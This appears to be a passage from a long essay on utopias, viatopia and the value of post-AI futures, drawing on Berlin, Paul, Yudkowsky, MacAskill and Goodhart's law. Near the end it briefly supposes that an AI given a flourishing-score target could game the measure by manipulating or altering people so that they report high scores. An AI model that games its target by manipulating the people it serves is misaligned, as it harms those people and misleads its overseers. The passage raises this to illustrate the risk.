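This explains a good deal about books, but it may not be true of life. If happiness were only relief, it would always wear off, and nobody could have a lasting good life, with or without abundance. Orwell didn't go that far, and the Swedish lottery winners are some evidence against it, because they were still a little more satisfied with their lives many years after the draw. Curing a toothache is still worthwhile, even though it won't bring permanent bliss.

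Robin Hanson, whom Karnofsky quotes, has a less flattering explanation. He thinks we praise peace, justice and comfort because it makes us look good, but really crave a fight in which we can rise above other people. A utopia gives us few excuses to fight, so our support for it is "paper thin". This might explain why readers admire a peaceful society but find it dull. The explanation is hard to test, though, because Hanson can attribute any sincere enthusiasm for peace to a wish to look good. Rising above others is also a positional good, so no society can supply it to everyone in the same contest.

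### Goods that get in each other's way

Karnofsky and Orwell attribute the difficulty to the limits of description and imagination. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin saw a deeper fault in one kind of utopia, the perfect society in which all good things exist together in full. In essays from the 1950s to the 1980s, he argued that the idea itself doesn't make sense, because there are many real goods and some of them can't be fully combined. Complete freedom for the strong may leave the weak with very little, strict justice leaves no room for mercy, and a carefully planned life can't also be spontaneous.

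Abundance would end some of these conflicts, because they come from a shortage of money or time. Ruth now has to choose between earning more and seeing more of her son, but with a secure income she wouldn't have to. Other conflicts would remain however rich she became. If Leila sings badly at her own birthday party and asks Ruth what she thought, Ruth can't be both completely honest and completely kind.

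The same thing happens to whole societies. *Call for submissions*, an invitation to suggest questions for a survey about the future, draws on Bostrom's idea that some later invention might let a few people destroy civilisation. If that is true, a society may be unable to have rapid technological progress, privacy from the state and a high degree of safety all at once. The invitation also contrasts people who want forests and slow living with people who want fast technological change and more consumer goods. These two groups might want different kinds of country even if they agreed on all the facts.

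Berlin's argument is strong against the possibility of a perfect society but much weaker against the possibility of a better one. A parent can't be both perfectly strict and perfectly indulgent, but some parents are much better than others. His examples do help explain why utopias make readers uneasy. A description in which everybody is free, equal, safe and spontaneous has probably left out some of the trade-offs, and readers can sense the omission without being able to name it.

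### Judging a life before living it

Even if an author described a future perfectly, readers might be unable to tell whether they would like it. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul asks readers to imagine being offered the chance to become a vampire, with no way to change back. Their friends have all done it and say that it is wonderful, but that no one can understand what it is like without trying it.

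Paul argues that you can't decide whether to become a vampire the way people often make big decisions, by imagining what each option would be like and choosing the one they expect to prefer. You can't imagine what being a vampire is like, so you can't say how good it would be for you. Becoming one would also change what you care about. You may find the idea of drinking blood disgusting now and love it afterwards, and it isn't clear which reaction should decide the matter. Paul thinks having a first child is like this in both respects. She suggests that people facing such choices ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like, since they can't work out whether they will enjoy it.

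One objection is that we can learn from people who have already had the experience. A couple deciding whether to have children can ask parents, or read surveys of thousands of them. Paul replies that averages don't tell you how you in particular will respond. Averages are still better than nothing, but nobody has lived in a plastic utopia, so Ruth would have no surveys to read and nobody to ask if she were offered a mind that was never bored.

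But much of what people hope for from AI isn't transformative in this sense. Ruth doesn't need to have had Alzheimer's disease to know that a cure would be good, and she can imagine fairly well what life would be like without rent to pay. Paul's argument matters most for the more radical futures in Karnofsky's range, where people alter their minds and bodies as well as their circumstances.

### A Tuesday under the laws of fun

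Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that authors could do better if they understood why utopias fail. Having written a series of essays that he called Fun Theory, he condensed their advice into *31 Laws of Fun* (Yudkowsky, 2009), for people who want to imagine a world worth living in. These are the main ones, in plainer words:

- Picture an ordinary day after people have got used to the place, and ignore the moment when they hear the good news.
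- Replace drudgery with better challenges, and don't simply make life easier.
- Keep giving people new things to learn, and let their lives improve over time in ways they can't fully predict.
- Engage their bodies and senses as well as their brains.
- Let people do things for themselves, with tools they understand.
- Make actions have lasting consequences, so that a life is more than a series of unconnected games.
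- Don't make people compete with gods, or with six billion other humans.
- Remember that an extra option can make someone worse off.
- Keep people involved with one another, and don't give them artificially perfect partners.
- Change the surroundings before changing anybody's mind.
- Give people something to care about besides themselves, even when few victims are left to rescue.

Suppose Ruth has lived with material abundance for ten years. On an ordinary day, a machine cooks her a perfect breakfast. She spends the morning commanding a ship in a thrilling simulated storm, which resets at noon. In the afternoon, another machine makes her a bowl in exactly the shade of blue she likes. She has dinner with a companion designed to find her fascinating. Each part of the day is pleasant, and after a month of such days she might well feel like the tennis players in *Walden Two*.

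Under the law about lasting consequences, Ruth has a real rowing boat instead of the simulated ship. She has been building it since October. She measured one plank badly in November and has had to adjust every later plank to compensate. In April she will find out whether the boat floats or leaks.

The law about doing things for yourself changes how Ruth builds the boat. A machine could finish it in a morning, but she uses a saw, a plane and a steam box to soften the wood, and she understands how they all work. By February she can work a plank in ways she couldn't in October.

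Leila illustrates the law about involvement with other people. Bending a steamed plank into place takes two people, and they have only a short time before it stiffens. Leila arrives forty minutes late, the plank cracks, and they argue. They have dinner together anyway, and Leila says something rude about the November plank. Yudkowsky tells authors that their characters won't find life boringly easy as long as they can make things difficult for each other.

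The second version of Tuesday is less dull than the first and much less alien, because people in Leeds could live it now. But it suits only people who like boats. Alicorn (2012) made a similar point in *Local Ordinances of Fun*, a reply to Yudkowsky that uses his laws to show how one person's rules for a good life can fail to suit another. An author would have to design a different Tuesday for Alicorn, and another for each of Ruth's neighbours.

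The laws also conflict with each other. Yudkowsky says that having a way around a challenge makes it feel less real, even to someone who refuses to use it. By that law, the machine that could finish the boat before lunch spoils Ruth's work even if she never uses it. But if somebody took the machine away for her benefit, she would have less control over her own life, which authors are supposed to protect under another law. Chess players and the walkers on Snowdon seem to manage even though they could take a shortcut, so he may be too pessimistic here. He leaves readers to work out how to satisfy all the laws together.

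Some of Yudkowsky's laws are about stories. He allows that abolishing pain altogether might be right in real life, but says that fiction for human readers can't do it. Ending toothache, for example, would give novelists less to write about but harm no one else. An author who follows the laws may therefore describe a world that is better to read about than a duller one but worse to live in.

Yudkowsky's advice on strangeness is the opposite of Karnofsky's cautious end. He says that parts of our world would delight Benjamin Franklin and others would horrify him, because the world has improved, and that a truly better world should shock its own author at first. A reader asked how he knew the world had improved, since Franklin might be horrified by things that really are horrifying. That seems a fair reply, because if good and bad futures would both shock us, we can't use the shock to tell them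 apart.

### Hard to describe, hard to agree on, or impossible

The arguments in this table are often used to show that utopia is a foolish idea, but they support different conclusions.

| Argument | Hard to describe? | Hard to agree on? | Impossible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: detailed utopias sound dull, homogeneous and alien | Yes | Yes, if everyone must live in the same one | No |
| Orwell: people picture happiness as relief | Yes | Partly, since people want relief from different things | Only if happiness is nothing but relief |
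| Hanson: people crave contests they can win | Partly, since peace makes a poor story | Yes | Only if everyone must win the same contest |
| Berlin: real goods conflict | Partly, since an honest description has to include the losses | Yes | Yes for a perfect society, no for a much better one |
| Paul: some experiences can't be judged in advance | Yes | Yes, since nobody can settle the dispute beforehand | No |

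None of these difficulties shows that a much better future is impossible. The best argument for impossibility is about a perfect future. The physicist David Deutsch, who accepts that argument, told Scientific American that the world will never be perfected, even when everything we now think of as a problem is gone, but he still expects progress to continue.

A possible future may still be very hard to reach. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025) compares reaching a near-ideal future to sailing to an uninhabited island. The crew are more likely to arrive if the island is large, close and easy to see, and if their instruments work. They may sail past an island they can't describe, but their inability to describe it isn't evidence that it doesn't exist.

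A farmer's wife near Leeds in 1300 could not have described anaesthetics, antibiotics or a maternity ward, and a description of the masks and knives might have terrified her. But she could have said that she wanted fewer women to die in childbirth, and her neighbours would have agreed.

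## Steering towards a good future without a blueprint

People who can't describe the future they want still have to decide what to do next. They could choose an ideal society anyway and work towards it, or they could deal with the worst problems one by one. They could also aim for what the philosopher William MacAskill calls viatopia, a good position from which to choose later.

### Recipes for the future

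The political theorist Lyman Tower Sargent argued in *In Defense of Utopia* (2006) that people have to imagine better societies to improve their own. He also thought a utopia becomes dangerous when its supporters treat it as the only right answer and impose it by force. A country can avoid that danger by debating several utopias.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, MacAskill also described picturing a future with advanced AI that people would feel really good about, then working backwards to find the ways they could fail to reach it.

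*Viatopia* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, rejects working out an ideal end state and heading straight for it. It points out that writers since Plato have confidently described ideal societies that now look dystopian, and argues that our descendants will probably find our ideals just as wrong. The record is more mixed, though. The island in Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516) has slaves, and people need permission to travel, but it also has a six-hour working day and tolerates several religions. More's readers would have done well to copy parts of the island, but not all of it.

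People who want radical change may still refuse to draw up plans for what follows. Marx and Engels wanted to replace capitalism, yet Marx mocked the idea of writing recipes for the cookshops of the future. The political theorist David Leopold, in *On Marxian Utopophobia* (2016), finds three reasons for this in their work. They thought blueprints were undemocratic, because later generations should decide for themselves, and that blueprints required knowledge of the future that nobody has. They also thought blueprints were unnecessary, because history would produce the solutions anyway.

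Leopold finds none of these arguments convincing. A plan doesn't take away anyone's choice if they can vote it down, and a rough plan doesn't need an exact forecast. Later events have most undermined the belief that history would supply the answers. Revolutionaries who took power in Marx's name had to invent institutions quickly, and Marx had left them little to judge the results by.

Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, sees this gap in the AI industry. He said in his Harvard lecture that San Francisco has plenty of positive visions of technology, including flying cars and nuclear fusion, but no positive vision of the institutions to go with it.

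### One problem at a time

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper told reformers to fight the greatest and most urgent evils in their society rather than pursue its greatest ultimate good. He called this piecemeal engineering. People agree more easily about evils than about ideals, as Karnofsky's survey also suggested. A government that changes one thing can see whether the change worked and reverse it if it didn't. If it changes everything at once, it can't tell which change caused which result, and it will be tempted to silence people who complain before the work is finished.

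The futurist Kevin Kelly later called a similar outlook protopianism. His protopia is a society that gets slightly better each year, although its solutions keep producing new problems.

MacAskill sees a lot in favour of protopianism but doubts that it can cope with superintelligence, because many huge problems would arrive together and people would need some way to rank them. For example, they might have to choose between speeding AI up to cure diseases and slowing it down to become wiser and safer first. He compares protopians to someone who always takes the next step uphill and so ends up on top of the nearest hill, which may be a small one. Ball similarly argues that a society without a sense of the long-term futures it wants could end up somewhere it dislikes, even if every decision along the way was wise.

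Popper has a better reply than MacAskill allows. A small group seizing control of superintelligence would be an urgent evil by anyone's standards, so a piecemeal engineer could put preventing it ahead of curing cancer. Popper's method also depends on being able to undo mistakes, which is a reason to be very careful about irreversible steps. The method works less well for problems that aren't making anyone suffer yet. If a company claimed most of the nearby stars next year, nobody alive would be worse off right away, and a list of urgent problems might leave it out.

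### What counts as a viatopia

MacAskill defines viatopia as a stage society passes through, from which it is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. The name roughly means "by way of this place". He compares it to the position of a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life but knows that a good education will keep her options open.

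In a footnote he defines a viatopia more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible" outcome. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as judged by a very intelligent and well-informed observer today. Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is.

Read literally, this definition includes some alarming societies. If extinction counts as zero, a society with a 50 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 50 per cent chance of extinction is a viatopia, because its expected value is exactly half of the best feasible value, while a peaceful, happy society certain to get 40 per cent of that value is not. MacAskill can't want people to aim for that gamble, since he also lists a very low risk of catastrophe among the things a viatopia might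 have. For moral views that don't put numbers on outcomes, he defines a viatopia as a state very likely to lead to a near-best outcome and very unlikely to lead to an astronomically bad one. This second definition excludes the gamble and seems closer to what he means.

MacAskill describes what such a society would contain by extending John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", which are things rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, freedom of thought and wealth. He suggests that there are also "societal primary goods", which would help a society whatever future its people were aiming for. His examples are material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology, gains from trade, a very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war and other contests that leave the parties worse off overall.

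Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that Rawls's primary goods aren't equally useful for every plan of life. The same is true of powerful technology. It does little for people who want to live without it, and they may find it harder to keep their way of life in a society that has plenty. The objection applies much less to avoiding catastrophe, because almost any plan for the future requires people to survive.

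MacAskill adds conditions that would help a society reflect well. The society should keep a wide range of futures possible, and encourage and help people to think about their values. It should arrange its debates so that better arguments win over time, and make decisions in ways that give people as much as possible of what they value. It should also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

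The "long reflection" that MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed earlier is one candidate for a viatopia. It is a stable period in which humanity is safe from disaster and debates what the most flourishing society would be. MacAskill no longer wants to assume that the period has to be long, because superintelligence might do the thinking quickly. He mentions Nozick's framework for utopia as another candidate.

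To see how the three policies differ, suppose a company could finish an AI next year that would cure several cancers but leave the company more powerful than any government.

| Policy | What a government would ask | What it would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Aim at an ideal society | Does this bring our ideal closer? | Allow it only if the ideal has room for such a company |
| Fix urgent problems one by one | What is doing the most harm now? | Allow it for the sake of the patients, unless the company's power looks just as urgent |
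| Aim for viatopia | Could people still change course afterwards? | Delay it until somebody can hold the company to account |

People would die as a result of the viatopian answer. Someone with one of those cancers could fairly ask how sure the government was that a delay would help.

### A future that everybody likes

MacAskill thinks the delay could be worth it because a future could please everyone in it and still miss most of the value it could have had. He and Fin Moorhouse make this claim in *No Easy Eutopia*, part of Forethought's *Better Futures* series from August 2025. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one.

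Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people who are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, and animals hardly suffer. Someone with relaxed liberal views would call this at least mostly great, but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that its people could still be making moral mistakes. They point out that most people since the invention of farming have lived among serious wrongs, such as slavery and the subjugation of women, which often weren't obvious even to the victims.

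For example, people might own vast numbers of digital beings and treat them like any other software. If those beings have lives that can go well or badly, most of the population could be much worse off than it needed to be. Giving digital beings votes could also be a mistake, since they could multiply until they outvoted everyone else. Or people could act on a mistaken theory of well-being. Today a hedonist and an objective-list theorist both want Ruth to have money, health and education. But with technology that can design minds, the hedonist might fill the galaxy with blissful creatures that never learn or love anything, and the objective-list theorist would think nearly everything of value had been lost.

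Eliezer Yudkowsky had already gone further in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, arguing that human values have many parts and that losing just one could make the future worthless. A powerful mind with nearly all our values but no sense of boredom might find the single best experience and replay it forever. In 2011 he compared this to getting nine of the ten digits of his phone number right, which doesn't connect you to somebody 90 per cent like him. Yudkowsky was mainly worried about machines with the wrong goals, whereas Moorhouse and MacAskill think people could lose most of the future's value while still in charge and without anyone complaining.

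*Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (Brobin, 2026) suggests that the value of the future may work like a product, in which one low factor lowers the whole result. Suppose it depends on ten things, such as freedom, happiness, diversity and the treatment of animals, and a society gets 80 per cent of the way on each. Averaging the ten scores would give 80 per cent, but multiplying them gives about 11 per cent. Even 90 per cent on each gives only about 35 per cent.

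In Moorhouse and MacAskill's own version, a future's score is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The factors average 0.5, but the scores average only 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others scores 0.034, which is about 7 per cent of the 0.48 scored by a future better than 99.9 per cent of them. So a society could do better than most and still achieve only a small fraction of what was possible.

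This affects what MacAskill thinks people should work on. In an example that Brobin quotes, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and a surviving humanity gets 10 per cent of the possible value. Guaranteeing survival would add 2 percentage points to the expected value, while guaranteeing the best future for survivors would add 72, or 36 times as much. These figures are illustrative, and the ratio depends heavily on the 10 per cent assumption. If survivors could expect 60 per cent of the possible value, guaranteeing survival would add 12 points and guaranteeing the best future would add 32, less than three times as much.

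### Do the factors multiply?

Some views of value certainly involve multiplication. On the view that only total well-being matters, the value of a population is by definition the number of people times their average well-being.

It is much harder to believe that the values of freedom and health simply multiply. If they did, curing malaria in a country with almost no freedom would achieve almost nothing, yet it would be wonderful for the people who would otherwise have died. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that someone whose life is excellent except for chronic pain or severe depression may have a level of well-being closer to an ordinary person's than to that of someone with no such problem. That is plausible for depression, which spoils the enjoyment of everything else, but not for every gap in a life, since a woman who has never cared for music doesn't lose most of the value of her marriage.

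Perhaps some factors multiply and others add up. Suppose that only two of the ten multiply, say the number of lives and freedom from terrible suffering, and that the other eight are averaged into a third factor. A society that scores 80 per cent on every factor then has a total of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 per cent, which is just enough for a mostly great future. The same society would get only 11 per cent if all ten multiplied.

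The factors may also not be independent. If a good future required ten independent decisions to go right, each with an 80 per cent chance, all ten would go right 11 per cent of the time. If the decisions all depended on one thing, such as having an honest government, all ten would go right 80 per cent of the time. Real societies are probably somewhere in between, since countries that treat one group decently often treat others decently too.

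Moorhouse and MacAskill define amounts of value using gambles, so readers can test their own opinion. Would it be better for humanity to get the common-sense utopia for certain, or to have a 60 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 40 per cent chance of dying out soon? Anyone who prefers the certain utopia values it at no less than 60 per cent of the near-best future. Most people would probably strongly prefer the certain utopia, which is why Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious. They add that someone could hope the gamble happens and still think it wrong to choose it for other people.

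They believe that intuition misleads us here because we can't feel the difference between a happy planet and a billion happy planets. That may be so, but someone who cares about how people's lives go, rather than how many people there are, isn't necessarily mistaken to find many futures good enough. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one author warns against assuming that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value would be barren. Our own world with all the pain removed might have no more value than that, and most of us would be delighted to live there.

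### No starships before 2100

MacAskill promised later essays on what a viatopia would be like in practice. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page, which lists work up to April 2026, has no second essay explicitly about viatopia, but several essays deal with parts of it, including world government and the character of AI systems.

His clearest example, from an 80,000 Hours interview with Robert Wiblin published in April 2026, is his proposal that nobody should settle other star systems before 2100. Whoever leaves first might keep what they reach forever, because later ships may never catch up. He doesn't think humanity is ready to decide who should own the galaxy, or whether anyone should. He calls such a firm commitment to keep a question open "lock-out". He thinks the United States Constitution did something similar by fixing a process that allows for experiment and free speech.

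People give up little under a ban like this for now, since nobody can send a colony to another star. If AI made starships possible in 2050, they would give up more, and somebody would have to enforce the ban against people who had good reasons to go.

Another example is who builds superintelligence. Some people worried about human extinction want very few organisations to control the most dangerous technology, because any organisation that controls it could make a fatal mistake. MacAskill disagrees, because a single ruler would probably have the wrong values and no equals to argue with. If governments take over the project, he would prefer a coalition of democracies to run it rather than the United States alone. He says any one democracy has a reasonable chance of turning authoritarian during the transition, but five are unlikely to all do so.

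If each of five countries had, say, a one in five chance of falling, and the chances were independent, the chance of all five falling would be about one in 3,000. But they probably aren't independent, since all five governments would face the same temptation from the technology at once. MacAskill accepts that any such project risks concentrating power, and he isn't sure whether it would be better than leaving the work to regulated companies.

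### Who does the reflecting?

MacAskill's list of conditions is vague, as he more or less admits by calling it provisional. Hardly anyone would oppose letting better arguments win, but people disagree about which arguments are better, and a government could claim that its censorship meets this condition. The ban on starships is more useful because it is specific enough to break.

A reader commenting on the newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, complained about the word "we". The reader argued that if people were able to have a productive discussion about where to go, they would already have had it, so the hope of agreement is itself utopian.

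Many people may not want the discussion. *Viatopia and Buy-In* (Arel, 2025) argues that most people are satisficers, who stop looking for improvements once they have enough, and that AI could give them far more than enough. Arel proposes making viatopia so attractive that people support it for its everyday benefits and gradually become wiser. This might work, but it comes close to leading people towards a conclusion they never asked to reach. Some people would also have a reason to avoid reflecting. For example, they may prefer not to start if they suspect that careful thought would convince them that they should give away most of their money.

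People who do reflect may still disagree. As Brobin explains, Moorhouse and MacAskill think much of today's moral agreement is about things that are useful for many purposes, and that it could break down once technology lets each group pursue exactly what it values most. Because people begin from different values and trust different ways of thinking, a superintelligent adviser could correct the factual errors of Ruth's neighbours and still leave them as divided about God as before.

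Groups with different values could still make deals. If one group cares most about ending animal farming and another about protecting its holy places, each could give the other what it wants most while giving up little that it values itself. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this moral trade, and think it could produce a mostly great future even if only some people have the right values. But a group that knows what another cares about can also threaten it, for instance by saying it will build a thousand new factory farms unless the other group pays enough. A society would need to make moral trade easy and outlaw these threats, so someone would have to decide which offers are threats.

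Somebody would also have to decide when the reflection had gone on long enough, and they could end it when their own side was ahead. Another reader of MacAskill's essay suggested never ending the reflection, so that every answer stays provisional. Arel describes a similar proposal by Owen Cotton-Barratt for careful reflection at each step, with no final verdict. This removes the need to choose when to stop, but some decisions along the way, such as colonising a star system, would still be permanent.

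If AI did most of the thinking, the process might take months. Ruth could live to hear the result, but she might contribute almost nothing to it and be unable to follow the reasoning. Mill's worry about the good despot would apply to such a debate even if its conclusions were excellent.

### Leaving it to the market

A sceptic could say that society needs no plan or great debate because markets already steer it. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices bring together knowledge no planner could collect. People who want boats, music or forests can pay for them without everyone first agreeing about the good life. Rich people might also run out of things to buy for themselves and spend the rest of their money on improving the world.

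Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that this last point shows only that people will eventually spend their money on whatever they don't tire of buying, which might be charity or ever more statues of themselves. Markets also reflect only the preferences of people who have money, which leaves out future generations and animals. Ball's automated companies could also end up trading mostly with one another.

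MacAskill described to 80,000 Hours a further problem that he calls moral public goods. Suppose Ruth cares a thousand times more about a pound spent on herself than about a pound spent on the poor. Acting alone, she will keep her money. But if a law made a million people like her give £1,000 each, she would lose £1,000 and the poor would gain £1 billion, which she values as much as £1 million for herself. She would vote for the law, but she wouldn't give voluntarily, because she could keep her £1,000 and let everyone else pay.

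A market left alone would therefore underfund something that all these people want. It isn't clear that clever AI would fix this, since each person would still do better by not contributing. MacAskill adds that people who can edit their own minds might make themselves stop caring about the poor so that they have no reason to contribute. Laws and taxes are the usual remedy, so markets can do a lot of the steering, but voters have to do some of it.

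### When flourishing becomes a target

Several proposals from 2026, including *Optimising for Flourishing* and *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, would steer society by measuring how well people are doing. Governments that watch only GDP could miss a great deal, since GDP can rise while people become lonelier. Laukkonen and colleagues want AI systems themselves to support flourishing.

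Whoever designs the measure has to decide what counts and how to combine it, so the question of whether goods multiply comes up again. On an index with six parts, like the one in the Global Flourishing Study, a man might score 9 out of 10 on everything except relationships, where he scores 1, while his sister scores 7 on everything. A simple average puts him ahead, by 7.7 to 7. A geometric mean, which multiplies the six scores and takes the sixth root, puts her ahead, by 7 to 6.2. The United Nations switched its Human Development Index to a geometric mean in 2010, so that a high income could no longer fully make up for a short life. Both formulas are defensible, and a government that chose one would be making a judgment about what makes a life good.

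A good measure can also become worse once people's pay depends on it. This is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments try to use them for control. In the 2000s, English hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that some patients had to wait outside in ambulances because the clock didn't start until they came through the door.

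Suppose the mayor of Leeds earned a bonus whenever the city's flourishing score went up. She could build youth clubs and fix the buses, but she could also raise the score without improving life in the city, by holding the survey the week after a music festival or making it hard for lonely people to take part. An AI with the same target would have more options, such as persuading people to expect less from life or, in a plastic utopia, changing them until they answered every question with a 10. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that, even without a survey, people could engineer themselves and their children to be highly satisfied with a mediocre world.

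It would help if an independent office ran the survey and changed the questions without warning, and if nobody's bonus depended on the answers. A city could then still learn from the survey that its teenagers were getting lonelier, and voters could debate why. Letting people choose their own goals, as Laukkonen and colleagues propose for AI, would also protect Ruth from an official's idea of a good life, but it would make her score hard to compare with anyone else's.

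Even an honest score leaves things out. Pettit's slave with the kind master could score well on all six parts of the Global Flourishing Study's index, which has no question about whether he is free to leave.
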